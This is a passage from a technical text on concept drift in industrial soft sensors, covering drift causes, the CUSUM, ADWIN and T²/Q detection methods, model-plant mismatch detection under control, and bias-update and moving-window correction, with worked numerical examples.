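| Drift of the laboratory or analyser | The analyser's error | Stays | Changes in the records only | Incremental or sudden |
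| Product grade | Sometimes nothing | Jumps | Stays if the inputs describe the recipe | Sudden and recurring |
| Season | Temperature of the air or cooling water | Moves | Stays if the inputs include that temperature | Recurring |
| Cleaning or new catalyst | Condition after the work | Jumps back if controllers had compensated | Jumps back, sometimes only partly | Sudden and recurring |

The last column broadly agrees with Urhan's *Soft Sensor Design in Chemical Processes Using Statistical Learning Methods* (2018), which classifies sensor failure and hardware replacement as abrupt changes, fouling and catalyst deactivation as incremental or gradual, and changes of feed supplier and season as recurring.

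How much each cause matters depends on the unit. *Current Status and Challenge on Soft Sensor* (Funatsu, 2016) reports a 2010 survey of Japanese companies that counted 319 soft sensors in use. Of these, 201 were used for distillation, which involves no reaction, so the relations between variables are simpler. Another 101 involved a reaction, alone or together with distillation, so catalyst decay could have directly affected at most about a third of the sensors.

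*Feedstock.* Urhan simulated this case with a stirred reactor that ran for 350 virtual days. The soft sensor received 19 process variables every ten minutes and a true product concentration every twelve hours. Urhan left the reactant concentration in the feed out of the inputs and varied it in steps and ramps across eight scenarios. The reaction rate is proportional to the amount of reactant, so a 5% drop in that concentration, from 19.1 to 18.1 kmol per cubic metre, lowers the product concentration by about 0.1, roughly twenty times the standard deviation of the simulated measurement noise. Had the feed concentration been an input, these changes would have been covariate shift. One of the 19 inputs, the coolant flow, probably reflects it anyway, because a weaker feed releases less heat and the temperature controller then cuts the flow.

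*Sensors.* Suppose the thermometer in the catalyst example starts to read 2 °C too high. If a controller uses it, the controller will hold the reading at 350 °C while the reactor runs at 348 °C, and conversion will fall by about 1.6 points. If no controller uses it, the reading will rise by 2 °C and the reactor will be unaffected. In both cases P(y|x) changes, because x is the reading, not the actual temperature.

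When an analyser drifts, the labels are wrong even though the plant and the inputs are fine. Updating the model on those labels would fit it to the analyser's error. Funatsu lists detecting such faults among the main uses of soft sensors, with an alarm when prediction and measurement differ by more than a threshold. But the same gap appears when the analyser is right and the model is out of date. An independent check, such as a repeat analysis, can distinguish the two cases, which the size of the gap alone cannot do.

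A polymer plant often makes many grades in one unit, each with its own limits on properties such as density. Switching grades deliberately and abruptly changes P(x). It need not change P(y|x), but if the model uses only current readings, P(y|x) changes temporarily because the reactor still holds material made under the old recipe. Funatsu explains that laboratory values arrive hours apart and hours late during these transitions, so plants discard polymer that already meets the new specification.

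Whether old data cover a grade also matters. In a further test by Cai and colleagues, a model trained only on people aged 25 or under was 66% accurate on the general population, and training on more people of all ages raised this to 73%. In another, young people were merely overrepresented, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. By analogy, reweighting old data may be enough for a grade the plant has rarely made, but a grade it has never made needs new samples.

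Cooling water is warmer in summer, which affects how well a distillation column condenses its vapour. If the water temperature is a model input, this seasonal change is covariate shift. A full year of training data covers most of the temperature range, but data from October to March alone does not.

*Cleaning and replacement* reverse a slow change in one step. Suppose engineers have updated the soft sensor in the catalyst example so that it uses an activity of 0.7 and correctly gives 0.80 at 365 °C. Maintenance staff then replace the catalyst and restart the reactor at 365 °C. The true conversion is now 0.90, but the soft sensor still gives 0.80, so the error is as large as it was before the update, with the opposite sign. A model that has followed the decay more closely has a larger error right after the replacement. Cleaning doesn't always restore the old state. In the BASF reactor, some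 coke residue survived every burn-off, so each "clean" state differed a little from the last.

### Shifts in y, shifts in x and changes of slope

In 2013 Hiromasa Kaneko and Kimito Funatsu of the University of Tokyo published a classification of changes for soft sensors. Funatsu (2016), in *Soft Sensor*, presents it as three plots of y against x, showing a shift in the y-values, a shift in the x-values and a change in the slope. Each change can be gradual (in the ordinary sense of slow), rapid or abrupt. Causes include catalyst loss and changes of raw material, but the classes are defined only by the shape of the change.

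A shift in x and a shift in y can change the line relating them in the same way. If y = b + m·x and the sensor for x begins to read s too high, then in terms of the new readings y = (b − m·s) + m·x. The slope is unchanged and the intercept is lower, as if y had shifted down by m·s. However, P(x) changes after a shift in x but not after a shift in y. Under the definitions used here, both shifts involve concept drift, and so does a change of slope.

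The list has no class for pure covariate shift. This makes sense because it covers ways in which models degrade, and a model of the right form doesn't degrade when the inputs move along an unchanged relation. With a straight-line fit to a curved relation, however, covariate shift can look like a change of slope. The best straight line for y = x² has a slope of 1 between 0 and 1 and a slope of 3 between 1 and 2. Kaneko and Funatsu later acknowledged in *Adaptive Soft Sensor Model Using Online Support Vector Regression* that nobody had yet described degradation for nonlinear relations.

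Fouling can look like a shift or a change of slope, depending on how much the inputs vary. Suppose a heat exchanger warms a cold stream by a fraction ε of the difference D between the hot and cold inlet temperatures, and fouling lowers ε from 0.6 to 0.5. This changes the slope of the relationship between D and the warming. But if D only varies between 98 and 102 °C, the old model overestimates the warming by 9.8 to 10.2 °C, and subtracting a constant 10 °C leaves an error of at most 0.2 °C, so the change looks like a shift in y. If D later rises to 150 °C, the corrected model predicts 80 °C of warming, but the true figure is 75 °C.

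The scale on which engineers express y matters as well. For the reactor at 365 °C, subtracting 0.10 from the soft sensor's output corrects it at that temperature, but at 370 °C it would again be wrong by about one percentage point. Taking logarithms of the conversion formula twice gives

ln[−ln(1 − y)] = ln a + ln(kτ)

On this scale, a fall in activity from 1 to 0.7 subtracts 0.357 at every temperature. This is a pure shift in y, so a bias update on the transformed value removes it completely.

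*Data-based Design of Inferential Sensors for Petrochemical Industry* (2021) compares seven sensors for a refinery's cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. A simple reference sensor used three inputs, and the other six used between 5 and 11. On random splits of the data, the reference sensor was the least accurate, with a typical error of 0.121 against 0.104 to 0.110 for the others. Near the end of the test record, operating conditions appeared to change considerably. The reference sensor still performed well, but the other sensors' predictions drifted away from the measurements. A bias update seemed sufficient to correct them, which suggests a shift in y. This is a single episode of about 19 measurements, but it supports the view that the choice of inputs partly determines whether a model drifts. It also illustrates a weakness of random splits, which cannot show how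 a model will do on later data because they mix early and late data in both training and testing.

The classes help in choosing a remedy. According to Funatsu, a time-difference model, which predicts the change in y from the change in x, handles shifts in x or y at any speed but fails when the slope changes. This is because subtracting y₁ = b + m·x₁ from y₂ = b + m·x₂ removes b and leaves m. A model refitted to a moving window of recent data handles all three classes if the change is gradual and none if it is abrupt. Just-in-time models, which use the stored cases most similar to the current inputs, handle shifts in x but not in y, probably because after a shift in y, old and new cases have the same x and differ only in y. Funatsu concludes that no adaptive model suits every class. *Review of adaptation mechanisms for data-driven soft sensors* (Kadlec, Grbić and Gabrys, 2011) uses drift theory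 to classify the updating methods.

### Where the drift vocabulary fits badly

Plant changes overlap. In mineral thickening, where solids settle out of a slurry, Zong and colleagues report that feed properties, settling behaviour and measurement faults affect the same soft sensor at the same time. Switching crude oils changes both the feed composition and the rate at which the heat exchangers foul, so one event produces a sudden drift and a new incremental one.

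Changes can also hide each other. Suppose the activity in the catalyst example has fallen to 0.9 and the thermometer now reads 4 °C too low. The controller holds the reading at 350 °C, so the reactor runs at 354 °C and the conversion is 0.80, as the soft sensor calculates. When a technician recalibrates the thermometer, the reactor cools to a true 350 °C and the conversion drops to 0.77. The data show an abrupt drift on the day of the recalibration, but the slow drift that caused it began months earlier.

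The causes of drift in a plant are often recorded in writing, but definitions of drift don't take these records into account. Zong and colleagues note that engineers record events such as a decline in ore grade or a change of reagent in shift reports and maintenance logs, and that ordinary soft sensors can't use these records. Their system uses a language model to read the logs and judge how much of the current error comes from each of five sources: a fixed offset, a proportional distortion, a hidden change in load, a change in response speed, or a new relation to the output. It then applies a limited correction to a frozen soft sensor. In tests on a thickener and a simulated penicillin fermentation, the system cut the average error by more than 20% in the main shift settings. It also uses delayed laboratory values and process signals, so the gain can't be attributed to the logs alone.

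Some plant change is also predictable. Kaneko and Funatsu found that the usual adaptive models handled rapid changes of slope poorly, so they added time to the inputs of a nonlinear model that they updated continually. It predicted well on simulated and industrial data. Time acts as a stand-in for the hidden state, but it never returns to an old value, so every prediction lies just outside the range of the training data and the model needs frequent updates to keep the gap small. Days since the last cleaning would be a better input for fouling because the count restarts after each cleaning and old runs cover the same range. It would work only if successive runs aged at a similar rate, which they would not with the crudes that Joshi compared.

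Operators can also cause drift, although the vocabulary makes it easy to think of drift as something that happens to the plant from outside. Raising the temperature to make up for lost catalyst activity may speed up the loss, since heat also causes catalyst decay. Switching a controller to manual removes the link from measured conversion to temperature. In the scheme of Barboza and colleagues, this is "structural drift", a change in which variables cause which, and it can change P(y|x) abruptly without any change in the equipment.

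Good control also leaves less evidence of which kind of change has occurred. Cai and colleagues divide a model's extra error into three parts, which come from more frequent cases that the model always predicted poorly, a changed relation at inputs common to the old and new data, and inputs that were rare or absent before. They can measure the changed relation only where the two sets of inputs overlap, which is the limit that Chen and Xia describe. If the fresh-catalyst data cover 345 to 355 °C and the present data cover 363 to 367 °C, the records alone can't show whether the relation has changed, even though the laboratory values show that the soft sensor is wrong. Refitting to recent data has a similar limit. In *Ensemble Locally-Weighted Partial Least Squares Model and Its Application to Industrial Plants* (2015), Kaneko and Funatsu point out that a model built only from recent data can't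 adapt to rapid changes when those data vary little, as they do under good control.

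## Detecting that a model is out of date

Engineers can look for evidence that a model is out of date in its errors and its inputs. Errors are the better evidence, but they come late because engineers can calculate them only when a laboratory sample arrives. Inputs are available at once, and engineers can compare them with the data used to fit the model, but a detector that uses only inputs can miss serious drift or raise an alarm when the model is still accurate.

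### Control limits and the CUSUM test

Let e be the laboratory value minus the soft sensor's output. While the model is good, e varies around zero with some standard deviation σ, which engineers estimate from a period when they trusted the model. The simplest check raises an alarm whenever e falls outside control limits of ±3σ. Normally distributed errors cause a false alarm about once in 370 samples. The check soon catches a gross failure, but it takes 44 samples on average to detect a steady error of 1σ because it uses only one sample at a time.

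The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations that point the same way. With y = e/σ, it keeps two running sums, both starting at zero:

C⁺ₙ = max(0, C⁺ₙ₋₁ + yₙ − k)

C⁻ₙ = max(0, C⁻ₙ₋₁ − yₙ − k)

C⁺ grows when the errors tend to be positive and C⁻ when they tend to be negative, and an alarm sounds when either exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k is usually half the shift engineers want to detect quickly. The standard settings for a shift of 1σ are k = 0.5 and h = 5. While the errors average zero, each step lowers both sums by 0.5 on average, and the maximum with zero keeps them from going negative. Once the errors average 1σ, C⁺ rises by an average of 0.5 per step, so it takes about ten steps to reach 5.

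*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter on statistical quality control, uses an example of 15 simulated measurements whose true mean starts at 50, with a σ of 5. After the seventh measurement, the true mean rises to about 56.5, a shift of 1.3σ.

| Measurement | Value | y | C⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
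| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

The alarm comes at measurement 12, five samples after the change. None of the 15 values reaches the upper control limit of 65, so control limits alone would not have raised an alarm.

The sum also gives an estimate of the new mean, μ + σ(k + C⁺/N), where N is the number of samples since C⁺ was last zero. Here N is 11 and the estimate is 55.2. The estimate is too low because C⁺ had been slightly above zero since the second measurement, so the average includes six values from before the change. An engineer who used it to correct a soft sensor would correct too little.

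An exponentially weighted average of the errors is a common alternative. With a weight of 0.2 on the newest value and limits set for the same false alarm rate, it flagged the same data at measurement 10, though on average the two tests take equally long to detect a 1σ shift.

### How long detection takes

The average run length is the average number of samples before an alarm. SAS, the statistics software company, publishes tables of it for CUSUM. For the standard settings, these match the tables in the chapter on control charts. The control-limit figures below follow from the normal distribution.

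| Steady error | Samples to alarm, 3σ limits | Samples to alarm, CUSUM | CUSUM, daily samples | CUSUM, weekly samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 15 months | 9 years |
| 0.25σ | 281 | 139 | 4½ months | 2 years 8 months |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 38 | 5 weeks | 9 months |
| 1σ | 44 | 10.4 | 10 days | 10 weeks |
| 2σ | 6.3 | 4.0 | 4 days | 4 weeks |
| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2–3 days | 2–3 weeks |

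A ten-day detection delay is long for some units. The operators of the BASF reactor burn off its coke every four to seven days, so if a 1σ error began at the start of a cycle, daily sampling would usually not detect it until after the cycle had ended. Sampling every eight-hour shift would cut the delay to three and a half days. Any delay in the laboratory results adds the same amount to the detection delay. When Oda held back the labels in a simulated stream by 1,000 and then 2,000 samples, detection moved from 1,300 samples after the change to 2,300 and 3,300.

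The detection delay also depends on σ. If a fault shifts the error by 0.01 and σ is 0.02, the shift is 0.5σ and takes 38 samples to detect. If σ is 0.01, the same shift is 1σ and takes 10 samples. A more accurate soft sensor or a more repeatable laboratory analysis therefore makes drift easier to detect.

Changing the settings helps only a little. With k = 0.25 and h = 8, a 0.5σ error takes 29 samples to flag instead of 38, but false alarms come every 368 samples instead of 465. Starting both sums at h/2 is a better trade-off just after maintenance or a model update, when engineers have a particular reason to doubt the fix. A remaining 1σ error then takes 6.4 samples to flag instead of 10.4, and the average interval between false alarms drops only from 465 to 430.

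These tables assume that the error jumps to a new value and stays there, but fouling and catalyst decay make it grow slowly. Suppose it grows by 0.01σ a day. With daily samples and no noise, C⁺ stays at zero until the error passes 0.5σ on day 50 and reaches the threshold on day 82, when the error is 0.82σ. With weekly samples, the alarm comes on day 133, at 1.33σ. Noise tends to make both alarms earlier. Switching from daily to weekly samples makes detection seven times slower for a sudden change but only 1.6 times slower for this gradual one. The software package that Knoth (2024) describes in *Statistical Process Control* includes run lengths for a drifting mean, so engineers don't have to rely on the step-change tables.

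The tables also assume that successive errors are independent, which is doubtful in a plant where one batch of crude can last several days. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) reports that detectors monitoring a classifier's error rates, with thresholds set on shuffled data, raised false alarms in 68% to 99% of runs on two streams in their natural order. Resetting the thresholds on data in natural order removed the false alarms but left the detectors almost unable to find a deliberately added fault. Dependence between neighbouring samples explained part of the problem, and drift already in the streams explained the rest. Before using h = 5 from a table, engineers should therefore run the test on a long stretch of their own past errors and count the alarms.

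### An adaptive window

CUSUM requires a reference mean, a value of σ and a decision about what size of shift to look for. ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced in 2007, needs none of these. It keeps a window of recent errors, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. After each new error it tries different ways of splitting the window into an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than

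ε = √[ ½ (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) ln(4n/δ) ]

for some split, it raises an alarm and discards old values until no split differs by that much. Here n = n₀ + n₁, and δ sets the tolerated rate of false alarms. The window grows while the plant is steady and shrinks after a change, so the values left in it are the ones to use for refitting.

This generality makes ADWIN slower to detect a change. If a soft sensor has missed its tolerance on 10% of daily samples for a year and then begins to miss it on 40%, the formula with δ = 0.002 needs 97 more samples before a difference of 0.3 exceeds ε. Software versions use a tighter formula and react somewhat sooner. If the errors are normally distributed, the same rise corresponds to a steady error of about 1.4σ, which CUSUM would flag in about six samples. CUSUM is faster because it uses the size and sign of each error and assumes a known distribution, while ADWIN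 in this example receives only hits and misses and its bound has to hold for any distribution.

Both tests look for a change in the mean. If a soft sensor's errors grow equally in both directions, their mean stays at zero, so engineers should also test the squared errors.

Researchers have mostly tested such detectors on streams with many thousands of labels. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) tested ten of them, including CUSUM and ADWIN, on 16 streams and found that they generally did worse on gradual drift than on abrupt drift. The ranking also depended on which model produced the errors. Of three detectors compared on one gradually drifting stream, DDM, which looks for a rise in the error rate, scored highest when the errors came from a naive Bayes classifier and lowest when they came from a decision tree that kept learning. The usual score divides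 the time between false alarms by the detection delay and lowers the result for missed drifts. DDM got its top score while missing 70% of the drifts, because it rarely raised false alarms. Iovine and colleagues propose a score between 0 and 1 that multiplies the share of drifts found, the share of alarms that were correct and a factor for promptness.

In the same comparison, ADWIN took between 405 and 603 samples on average to detect a drift, and CUSUM took between 840 and 2,858. At one laboratory value a day, 405 samples take more than a year to collect. These delays don't apply directly to soft sensors, because a classifier's hits and misses contain less information than a soft sensor's numerical errors. But a plant can't count on published detectors working at their default settings.

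An alarm based on errors also doesn't identify what changed. Oda tuned ADWIN and related detectors to raise no false alarms on unchanging data, but they still raised alarms when only the input distribution had changed. These alarms were correct in one sense, since the model's errors had increased, but they don't show that P(y|x) changed.

### Monitoring the inputs with T² and Q

Between laboratory samples, engineers can check whether the current inputs resemble the data behind the model. Checking each input against its own normal range isn't enough, because process variables move together. Principal component analysis finds the few combinations of inputs, called components, that account for most of the variation in the old data. Each new reading then gives two statistics:

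T² = Σ t_r² / σ_r²

Q = Σ (x_p − x̂_p)²

In the formula for T², t_r is the reading's score on component r and σ_r is the standard deviation of that score in the old data, so T² measures how far the reading lies from the average along the components. In the formula for Q, x̂_p is the value of input p reconstructed from the components, so Q measures how far the reading departs from the usual relations between inputs.

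If two standardised inputs, such as a column's temperature and its steam flow, have a correlation of 0.9, their main component is their sum divided by √2 and has a variance of 1.9. The remaining component has a variance of 0.1. T² is the square of the main component divided by its variance, and Q is the square of the remaining component. If the data are normally distributed, 99% of readings have T² below 6.6, and 99% have Q below 0.66.

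| Temperature, steam flow (in standard deviations) | T² | Q | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 4.2 | 0 | None |
| 3, 3 | 9.5 | 0 | T² |
| 1.5, −1.5 | 0 | 4.5 | Q |

In the last row, each input is well within its own range, but the combination of high temperature and low steam flow rarely occurred in the old data. Q detects such combinations, so it is useful for finding faulty instruments. When one thermometer in a column starts to drift, its readings no longer match those of its neighbours.

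Kamohara, Takinami and colleagues applied both statistics at the Oita ethylene plant in *Integration of Product Quality Estimation and Operating Condition Monitoring for Efficient Operation* (2003). Their soft sensor estimated how much ethane remained in the ethylene product. The ethane must stay below a limit, but production is cheapest when it is close to that limit. The sensor had 340 inputs, which were the values of 17 process variables at 20 moments over the previous 275 minutes. They reduced these to 20 combinations by partial least squares, which is related to principal component analysis but chooses combinations for their ability to predict the target. They fitted the model on data from December 2001 to February 2002 and set 99% limits of 200 for T² and 100 for Q.

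The results cover three periods between November 2001 and August 2002. The soft sensor's relative error was almost always below 10%, except for about 100 hours in which the plant had trouble and the operators changed the conditions considerably. Both statistics went far above their limits in those hours, so the monitor correctly warned that the estimates were unreliable. By August 2002 the plant had installed an improved control system and was running closer to its optimum. T² rose markedly, but the soft sensor's errors remained small, so this was covariate shift that did not make the model less accurate. If the engineers had switched off the soft sensor whenever T² was high, they would have lost accurate estimates during this period of better operation.

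In the opposite and more dangerous failure, P(y|x) changes but P(x) doesn't, so T² and Q don't detect the change. This happens in the catalyst example when the reactor's controller relies on the soft sensor, because the temperature stays the same while the conversion falls.

### Recent tests of label-free detectors

Newer methods for detecting drift without labels have the same two weaknesses. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* compares 14 detectors on seven real data sets with drift added at known points. The comparison includes the ABCD algorithm twice, once monitoring the model's errors and once only the inputs. These are its average ranks for abrupt drift, where 1 is best and 14 is worst.

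| Added change | ABCD on errors | ABCD on inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Input columns swapped around | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| Labels of one class changed to another | 3.6 | 13.1 |
| One class made rarer | 8.0 | 13.1 |
| High values of one input removed | 8.1 | 12.7 |

The version that monitored inputs was the best of all 14 when the inputs changed dramatically and nearly the worst when the labels changed. The benchmark favours error-based detectors in one respect, because it supplies every label immediately. It also shuffles the data first, which removes the dependence between neighbouring samples, and omits incremental drift, the pattern that fouling and catalyst decay follow.

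Oda's tests showed the same result more starkly. A detector that trained a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones found the covariate shift within 1,000 samples and raised no false alarms, but it missed every change in the rule linking inputs to labels.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured how often label-free detectors raise alarms when nothing has changed. He compared daily batches of census records with a fixed reference set for 30 simulated days. One of the five detectors was the population stability index, which is common in credit scoring. It sorts each input into ten bins, compares the share of records in each bin with the reference, and by convention raises an alarm above 0.2. With 50 records a day, it raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 150 it did so on about 12 days, and with 300 or more on none. Sampling noise explains much of this. With ten bins and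 50 records, noise alone gives a single input an average index of about 9/50, or 0.18, and there were 14 inputs. Another column at Oita, the one with a daily laboratory value for benzene and toluene, has only hourly records. Collecting 200 of them would take more than eight days, and neighbouring hours are so alike that they would carry less information than 200 independent records.

The other detectors rarely raised false alarms, but some failed to detect real changes. When Singh gradually shifted the ages in the data, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares one input at a time, detected the largest shift on up to 90% of days. Maximum mean discrepancy, which compares all inputs jointly, detected almost nothing at its default settings. Singh reports that a stricter threshold, meant to correct for testing many inputs, greatly reduced false alarms, but his detailed counts are identical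 with and without it, possibly because the software had already applied the correction. Singh's experiment used no predictive model, so it can't show whether any of the alarms would have mattered.

Control charts can work without labels. Tan, Shih and colleagues built a detector on them at American Express and found that it detected drift better than earlier methods given the same limited computing power (*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, 2025). But as Bayram and colleagues note, a change in the data doesn't always affect a model's predictions, and without labels nobody can check whether it has.

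### When the measuring instrument is wrong

Tests on a soft sensor's errors treat the laboratory or analyser value as correct. Kano and Ogawa point out that industry usually does the same and blames the soft sensor when the two values disagree, although analysers also fail and the size of the difference doesn't show which one is wrong.

At Oita, Kamohara and colleagues used the T² and Q monitor as a third source of evidence. The plant measured ethane with a gas chromatograph, an instrument that separates a gas sample into its components, and this sometimes gave disturbed readings. They reasoned that the soft sensor is reliable whenever the plant runs under conditions like those in its training data, and drew up these rules:

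| Gap between chromatograph and soft sensor | Operating conditions | Verdict on the chromatograph |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Familiar | Good |
| Small | Unfamiliar | Good, but uncertain |
| Large | Familiar | Faulty |
| Large | Unfamiliar | Good; the soft sensor is probably wrong |

The third row is the most useful because it allows a statistical model to detect a fault in the instrument that supplied its training data. It also depends on the strongest assumption, that the soft sensor is accurate whenever its inputs are familiar, which can be wrong if a hidden variable has changed. In the catalyst example with the soft sensor in the control loop, the temperature is familiar and the gap is large, so the rules would identify a working chromatograph as faulty. Kamohara and colleagues developed the rules for a distillation column, where the assumption is safer because there is no catalyst to decay.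 They report that the system worked successfully but don't give the number of faults it found or false alarms it raised.

The timing of a gap can also help identify its cause. A gap that appears on the day of a recalibration suggests a change in the instrument, while one that grows over months in step with the amount of feed processed suggests a change in the plant.

### Finding drift under feedback control

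Model predictive controllers have the same problem as soft sensors, but it is harder to detect. In Kano and Ogawa's 2009 survey of Japanese companies, dealing with declining performance made up a third of the answers about the main problem in maintaining these controllers.

Suppose a controller's model assumes that one unit of steam raises the output by one unit, but fouling has reduced the true gain to 0.7. If operators raise the target by 10 units, the controller at first adds 10 units of steam. The output rises by only 7, so the controller keeps adding steam until the output reaches the target, which takes 14.3 units in total. As with the ageing heaters described earlier, only the controller's moves then show that anything has changed.

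Engineers could look for the mismatch in the model residual, which is the plant's output minus the model's prediction. Call it e, and let Δ be the error in the model's gain, u the controller's move and v the outside disturbances. Then

e = Δu + v

If someone varied u independently, e would follow it in proportion to Δ. But a controller calculates u from e. In a common form of the controller, u = Q(r − e), where r is the target and Q is the controller's gain (unrelated to the Q statistic). If the target doesn't change, so that r = 0, this becomes

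e = −u/Q

whatever the value of Δ. Data from a steady plant under control therefore show a perfect relation between residuals and moves, but it is the controller's own rule and contains nothing about the mismatch. With a target change of 10 units, the example gives e = 10 − 14.3 = −4.3 and u = 14.3, and the ratio is −0.3, which is the true Δ.

Badwe, Shah and colleagues (2008), in *Model-Plant Mismatch Detection in MPC Applications using Partial Correlation Analysis*, turned this into a method for controllers with many moves and outputs. Such a controller calculates all its moves from the same errors, so the moves are correlated with each other. A residual caused by a wrong model for one move will therefore correlate with the other moves too. Partial correlation measures how two variables are related after removing what other variables explain. The method has five steps:

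1. Choose a period in which the targets changed often enough.
2. Fit a model of each move as a response to the targets, and keep only the part of the move that the targets explain. This removes the disturbances.
3. From that part, subtract whatever the other moves can predict.
4. Subtract from each residual whatever the other moves can predict.
5. Correlate what is left of the move with what is left of the residual. A clear correlation points to a wrong model for that pair.

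The test used a simulated plant with three outputs and three working moves, and one day of data at one-minute intervals. The controller's model underestimated the effect of move 1 on outputs 1 and 2 by 50% and was otherwise exact.

| Residual | Correlation | Move 1 (wrong model) | Move 2 (exact) | Move 3 (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | Ordinary | −0.63 | 0.29 | −0.88 |
| Output 1 | Partial | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
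| Output 2 | Ordinary | −0.62 | 0.28 | −0.87 |
| Output 2 | Partial | 0.40 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

Ordinary correlation would have led engineers to suspect move 3, whose model was perfect. Partial correlation identified move 1 for both outputs with model errors, and it gave no significant values for output 3, which had none. It also located a wrong time delay of two samples. This shortens the plant test, since engineers need to disturb only one of the three moves to refit the two faulty parts of the model.

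Badwe and colleagues also applied the method to data from a unit that treats kerosene with hydrogen at Suncor's oil sands plant in Alberta. In a real plant, every part of the model is somewhat wrong, so the method has to find the errors that matter most. It also needs the controller's targets to change. Badwe and colleagues expect this to happen often, because an optimising program above the controller usually resets the targets regularly. If a reactor were held at one conversion for a whole run, its engineers would have to change the target on purpose.

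*Detection of Significant Model-Plant Mismatch Using Stepwise Method for Model-Based Control* shows that a significant partial correlation means a serious mismatch, but that a mismatch can be serious even when the correlation is small. This can happen when the move in question hardly varied during the chosen period, so that disturbances dominate the residual. In *Model-plant mismatch detection and model update for a run-of-mine ore milling circuit*, Olivier and Craig later used partial correlation to find wrong parameters in a model of an ore mill, but they did so in simulation, where the size of the error was known in advance.

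## Updating a model with recent data

The laboratory samples that reveal drift can also be used to correct it. Correction methods differ in how much of the model they change. The simplest adds a constant to the output, while the most extensive update thousands of weights in a neural network. Methods that change more of the model can correct more kinds of drift, but they need more samples and risk losing more of what the model learned earlier.

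Kadlec and colleagues sort adaptive soft sensors into three classes. Moving-window methods refit the model to the latest data and drop the rest. Recursive methods blend each new sample or batch into the existing model without storing old data. Ensemble methods keep several models and change their weights or add and remove models. A bias update is a recursive method because it needs only its last value and the new sample.

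### Bias update

A bias update leaves the model unchanged and adds a correction b to its output. Let e be the newest laboratory value minus the model's uncorrected output. After each laboratory sample, the correction becomes

b ← b + α(e − b)

where the gain α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 1 the correction simply equals the latest error. A smaller α averages over more samples.

The choice of α trades delay against noise. Suppose the model's error grows by r from one sample to the next, and e also contains random noise with standard deviation σ. To keep up, b has to grow by r per sample as well. Each update moves b by α times the remaining gap, so the gap settles at r/α. For the noise, each update keeps a share 1 − α of the old correction and adds a share α of the new error, so the variance V of b satisfies V = (1 − α)²V + α²σ². This gives a standard deviation of σ√(α/(2 − α)). The two parts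 combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. For r = 0.05σ the figures are:

| Gain α | Lag, r/α | Noise passed on | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.00σ | 0.16σ | 1.01σ |
| 0.1 | 0.50σ | 0.23σ | 0.55σ |
| 0.2 | 0.25σ | 0.33σ | 0.42σ |
| 0.5 | 0.10σ | 0.58σ | 0.59σ |
| 1 | 0.05σ | 1.00σ | 1.00σ |

The best gain satisfies α³ = (r/σ)²(2 − α)², which gives about 0.2 here. If the plant sampled weekly instead of daily, the same drift would amount to 0.35σ between samples. The best gain would then be about 0.62 and the combined error 0.88σ, so tuning can't make up for the missing samples. If the plant isn't drifting, a gain of 0.2 still adds 0.33σ of noise to a model that needed no correction.

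When the error jumps suddenly, a share (1 − α)ⁿ of the jump remains after n samples. In the catalyst example, replacing the catalyst turns a correction of −0.10 into an error of 0.10. With α = 0.2 and daily samples, the error falls to 0.033 after five days and 0.011 after ten. An engineer who knows the date of the replacement can set b back to zero and remove the error at once.

Faulty laboratory values affect the correction just as good ones do. At α = 0.2, a value that is wrong by 5σ moves b by 1σ, and a third of that shift remains five samples later. Bias updates also make drift harder to detect. In the example above, the corrected errors average only 0.25σ, and the CUSUM test needs about 139 samples to flag a shift that small. The drift shows up in b, so engineers should chart b as well as the errors.

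The method suits a shift in y, whether slow or sudden. If the slope has changed, it corrects the model only near the current operating point, as with the fouled heat exchanger.

Many commercial packages offer bias updates, often with a rule that changes b only when the laboratory value differs significantly from the prediction. *Data-based Design of Inferential Sensors for Petrochemical Industry* counts how often this rule would have triggered at a refinery in Bratislava. For the seven sensors on the cracking unit, 20 to 30% of the laboratory samples in the later half of the record would have triggered a correction, or about one every two or three weeks. The share was 75 to 85% on a second unit, which treats heavy gas oil with hydrogen and had a laboratory value almost every day. The refinery's own sensor for that unit had a single input and had recently begun to deviate after changes of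 feedstock and operating conditions. Sensors with 12 to 24 inputs did not need noticeably fewer corrections.

These counts measure maintenance effort, not accuracy, because the study did not correct the predictions it scored. They may also overstate the drift. When the researchers randomly mixed early and late data in both training and testing, the share of samples that triggered a correction was about the same for the cracking unit (23 to 28%) and higher for the other unit (87 to 91%). Steady ageing would have produced higher shares in the chronological split, so noise and short-lived operating conditions probably caused many of the triggers. Correcting a sensor after nine samples in ten is in effect adjusting each prediction by the last laboratory error, with α close to 1, and it brings the same noise.

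### Moving windows

When slopes change, engineers have to refit them. A moving window does this by choosing the coefficients β that minimise the squared errors over the last N samples only:

Σ (yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ)², for i from k − N + 1 to k

Here k is the newest sample. If the model were only a constant, the window would lag a steady drift by r(N + 1)/2 and pass on noise of σ/√N. A window of nine samples would then have the same lag and noise as a bias update with α = 0.2. Nine samples after a jump, however, the window has removed the resulting error completely, while the bias update still retains 13% of it.

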